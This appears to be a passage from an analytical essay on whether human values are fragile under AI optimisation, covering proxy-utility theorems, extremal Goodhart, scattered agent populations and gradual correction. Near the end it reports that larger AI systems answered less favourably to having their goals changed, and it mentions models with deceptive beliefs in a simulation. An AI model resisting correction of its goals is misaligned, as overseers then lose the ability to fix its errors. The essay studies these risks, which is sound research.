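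If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This alone needn't be a disaster, because the floor may be quite acceptable. The main theorem adds the condition that, loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, utility ends up at or below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy, however the robot searches for improvements.

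The two-good example is a case of this if the attributes are ln x and ln y, since neither logarithm has a floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is milder. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement quality raises each to about 7.1 and drives the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. Users may well be worse off than at the start, but overall utility is still 71% of the best possible. The theorem's frightening conclusion therefore depends heavily on how low the floors are.

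The theorem also depends on the attributes competing with each other. Its model leaves out any attribute that is maintained as a by-product of pursuing another, such as the health of workers whom the system still needs. Where attributes do compete, robots with different proxies may pursue quite different goals, but if all their proxies omit the same attribute, they share a reason to reduce it.

### Disaster without an omission

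The philosopher Neth objected in 2026 that this model covers only proxies that leave something out, whereas an agent might care about everything people care about but in a simplified way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) took up the objection and found that including every attribute isn't enough.

In the two-good example, an agent that maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y loses 0.02, as before. An agent that maximises 0.6x + 0.4y puts the same weights on the same goods, but it always gains by moving resources from y to x, so it gives y nothing even though it values y. An error in how an agent trades off goods can therefore do as much harm as leaving one out.

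Cross and colleagues proved when this can happen in a bounded world. For every outcome in which no attribute can be increased without reducing another, there is some agent that values every attribute and would push the world to that outcome. So if people would hate even one of these outcomes, an agent that cares about the same things they do could still bring it about. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

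A stricter test doesn't rule out every bad agent either. In another of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings between them. One setting makes two trains crash. The agent agrees with people about the other three but rates the crash highest. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and an agent could agree with people about all but one and still choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous worlds. They turn a good set of values into a disastrous one by adding a very thin spike in value at the worst possible state.

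These results show that disastrous agents can exist, not that training is likely to produce one. If training got one of a million railway settings wrong at random, the chance of it being the worst one would be one in a million. Cross and colleagues accept that their spike isn't natural and that they can't say how likely catastrophe is without a probability for each possible set of values.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural small error, in which the agent gets a little reward for something that is only a means. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 1,000 points, but the agent must then wait 100,000 steps before it can try again, which averages 0.01 points per step. If the proxy also awards 0.05 points per step for holding the resources the agent needs, the agent earns the most by holding them forever. It never reaches the goal, even though the proxy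 awards 20,000 times as many points for reaching it as for a step spent holding resources.

An extra goal doesn't always do this. According to *On the fragility of values*, an agent that maximises the right values plus something else would still produce a good world, as long as gains in the right values take few resources. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and maximises ½ln x + ½ln y plus the number of units it uses for roses. It uses 1 unit for people, divided ideally, and 99 for roses. People get as much as in the original example, though far less than they could have had. If the agent valued roses 1,000 times as much, people would get a thousandth of a unit. In this case, an extra goal is less dangerous than an omission, but only if the agent doesn't value it too highly.

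### Fragile values in a scattered population

All these results concern cases where one agent, or several agents with the same goal, controls the outcome. Suppose instead that two agents each control half of the resources, and one wants only x while the other wants only y. Either agent would cause a disaster if it controlled all the resources. Together they produce half a unit of each good, which is the ideal division. If the agent that wants x had 90% of the resources, the loss would be 0.51.

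This works because the two agents together want everything people want and nothing else. Suppose instead that there are 100 goods, each of 100 equal agents wants a different good, and people value only two of them. Then 98% of the resources go to waste, and the other 2% are divided ideally between the two goods people value. This is terrible, but still better than if all 100 agents wanted the same good, because people would then get nothing of at least one good they need.

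Scatter helps much more when agents have most human values and each lacks a different one. Suppose people value all 100 goods equally, and each of the 100 agents ignores one good and divides its resources equally among the other 99. Every good then gets resources from 99 agents, and the overall division of resources is exactly what people would have chosen. If all the agents ignore the same good, nobody produces it. The omissions Yudkowsky describes may therefore do no harm to a population when they are scattered, even though they may ruin it when every agent shares them. Shared omissions seem quite likely in practice, because some values are hard for every developer to measure.

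The examples rely on the premises for cancellation, especially that the agents' outputs add up and that no agent takes the others' share. For some human values, the outputs may not add up. One agent can grow the food that another neglects to grow, but it's harder to see how it could add variety to a life that another agent has made endlessly repetitive. And if one agent gains control of all the resources, only its own omission matters.

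### Learned values and wide targets

Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) questions the fragility argument, whose examples involve people writing down a definition of value and forgetting something. A person who tries to define a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine learning system that has seen many faces will usually include them. Grace expects learned values to be imperfect, as learned faces are, but much closer to human values than a written list would be.

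A common reply is that a powerful agent will look for the highest-scoring example of what it has learned to value, rather than a typical one, and a score that is accurate for ordinary cases may be badly wrong for extreme ones. Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), calls this "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that optimising for a proxy tends to make it a worse proxy. He writes that an agent's utility function may match the true one fairly well in familiar situations but not across the much larger range of options that extreme optimisation searches. The highest-scoring option would then be worth no more, on average, than a random one.

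How far this happens depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose an agent rates a million plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best plan is worth about 4.9. If the agent's errors are independent of the true values and follow the same bell curve, the plan it rates highest is worth about 3.4 on average, so searching hard still finds a good plan. But if very large errors are much more common than very large true values, the top-rated plan will probably be one the agent has hugely overrated, and its average value will be close to 0. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for the values that AI systems learn, and Carlsmith says the argument needs a better account of when and why the match breaks down.

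Agents could also search less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-rated options instead of always taking the top one. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% of a million plans has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing any particular disastrous plan. That is good protection for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance that at least one agent picks the disastrous plan can reach about 63%. A large population therefore needs a much lower risk per choice.

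The target may also be wider than Yudkowsky thinks. With 100 features, agents cluster at a distance of about 1 from the target. If every agent within 1.2 is acceptable, more than 99% of the population is acceptable. If the limit is 0.8, about one agent in 500 is acceptable. So in many dimensions, a fairly small disagreement about how much error people can tolerate leads to disagreement about whether nearly all agents are safe or nearly all are dangerous.

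The answer also depends on how we measure distance. If people care about only two of the 100 features, an agent is typically just 0.14 from the target on those two. Two sets of values that look similar to a person may also be far apart in a model's internal representation, or the reverse. Without an agreed measure, "slightly misaligned" doesn't mean very much, and people who disagree about whether value is fragile may be imagining different kinds of small error.

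### Whether the argument condemns other people

Carlsmith also asks whether the fragility argument would make people dangerous to each other. Some of his friends think a future of endlessly repeated bliss would be fine, or don't mind whether good experiences correspond to reality. By the standard of Yudkowsky's examples, their values would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on most everyday questions, but with unlimited power one group might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it.

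Many of the reasons for expecting an AI system's values to go astray also apply to humans. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, so an AI that reflects on its values could end up almost anywhere. Human minds are also full of conflicting motives, which people resolve in different ways. Many people also put themselves and their families first, so they want different things even when their characters are alike. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would justify distrusting everyone else, and even your future self, since reading another book could change your values.

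Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than an AI that wanted only paperclips. Defenders of the fragility argument could reply that humans would come to agree if they reflected long enough, since they have similar bodies, genes and ways of thinking. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. They could also reply that human desires tend to be satisfiable, so a person with enough would leave room for others. But then developers could try to give AI systems satisfiable desires too.

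I think Carlsmith's comparison weakens the claim that every small difference in values is fatal. If two people can have different values and each still think the other's ideal future worth having, at least some differences are harmless. The comparison doesn't show that the differences between people and AI systems are harmless too, because AI systems start much further from people than people do from each other. It also suggests that unchecked power is a large part of the problem. People with very different values have lived together tolerably well when none of them could impose a single goal on everyone else, and few would trust even a good friend to redesign the universe and ignore all objections.

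### Correction towards the target

Grace's second objection is that the fragility argument is strongest if an AI system takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI instead gains influence gradually in a world that people can still change, the outcome depends on whether people correct its values faster than its influence grows. Grace points out that the world is already full of individuals and companies with imperfect values, and that laws and social pressure hold many of them in check.

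Even weak correction makes a large difference to drift. Suppose chance adds an error with standard deviation σ to each feature in every generation, while correction removes a fraction k of the existing departure. The variance of each feature then stops growing and settles at

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-(1-k)^2}$$

With 100 features and σ = 0.1, a lineage with no correction is typically a distance of 10 from the target after 100 generations. If correction removes 10% of the departure each generation, the distance levels off at about 2.3, and if it removes half, at about 1.2. Correction also stops a steady push from moving the lineage away without limit. If the push is b per generation and correction removes a fraction k of the departure each generation, the departure levels off at b/k, which is 0.1 when b is 0.01 and k is 0.1.

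This assumes that people can measure every feature and know where the target is. If they measure only 90 of the 100 features, the 10 unmeasured ones alone will put the lineage about 3.2 from the target after 100 generations. That is more than the 90 measured features contribute, and it keeps growing. If the correctors aim at the wrong point, they will pull every lineage towards it and turn scattered errors into a shared one. In Eicher's simulation, updating the test to catch common deceptive beliefs made the models' true value worse, so more correction isn't always better.

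Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two remedies that work under certain conditions even when the proxy is incomplete. The first is to make the robot leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, people look at the current state of the world and tell the robot to increase the attributes that would now add the most utility for the resources they use. Each round makes people better off as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough.

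Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome. In each round, the robot trades off the attribute that currently offers the most utility per unit of resources against the one that offers the least, and leaves the others alone. In the two-good example, it would keep moving resources to whichever good was scarcer until the two were equal. People only have to recognise which attribute is most neglected at the time. That should be much easier than writing down all their values at once, though still not easy for something like the well-being of a community.

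The guarantee fails if the robot can do a lot of damage between updates. If it can destroy any amount of an attribute its proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee also requires the robot to let people change its goal, but when Mazeika and colleagues questioned AI systems, the larger ones gave answers less favorable to such changes. An agent that is slightly off the target but accepts correction may be safer than one that starts closer and refuses it, because people can reduce the first agent's errors over time.
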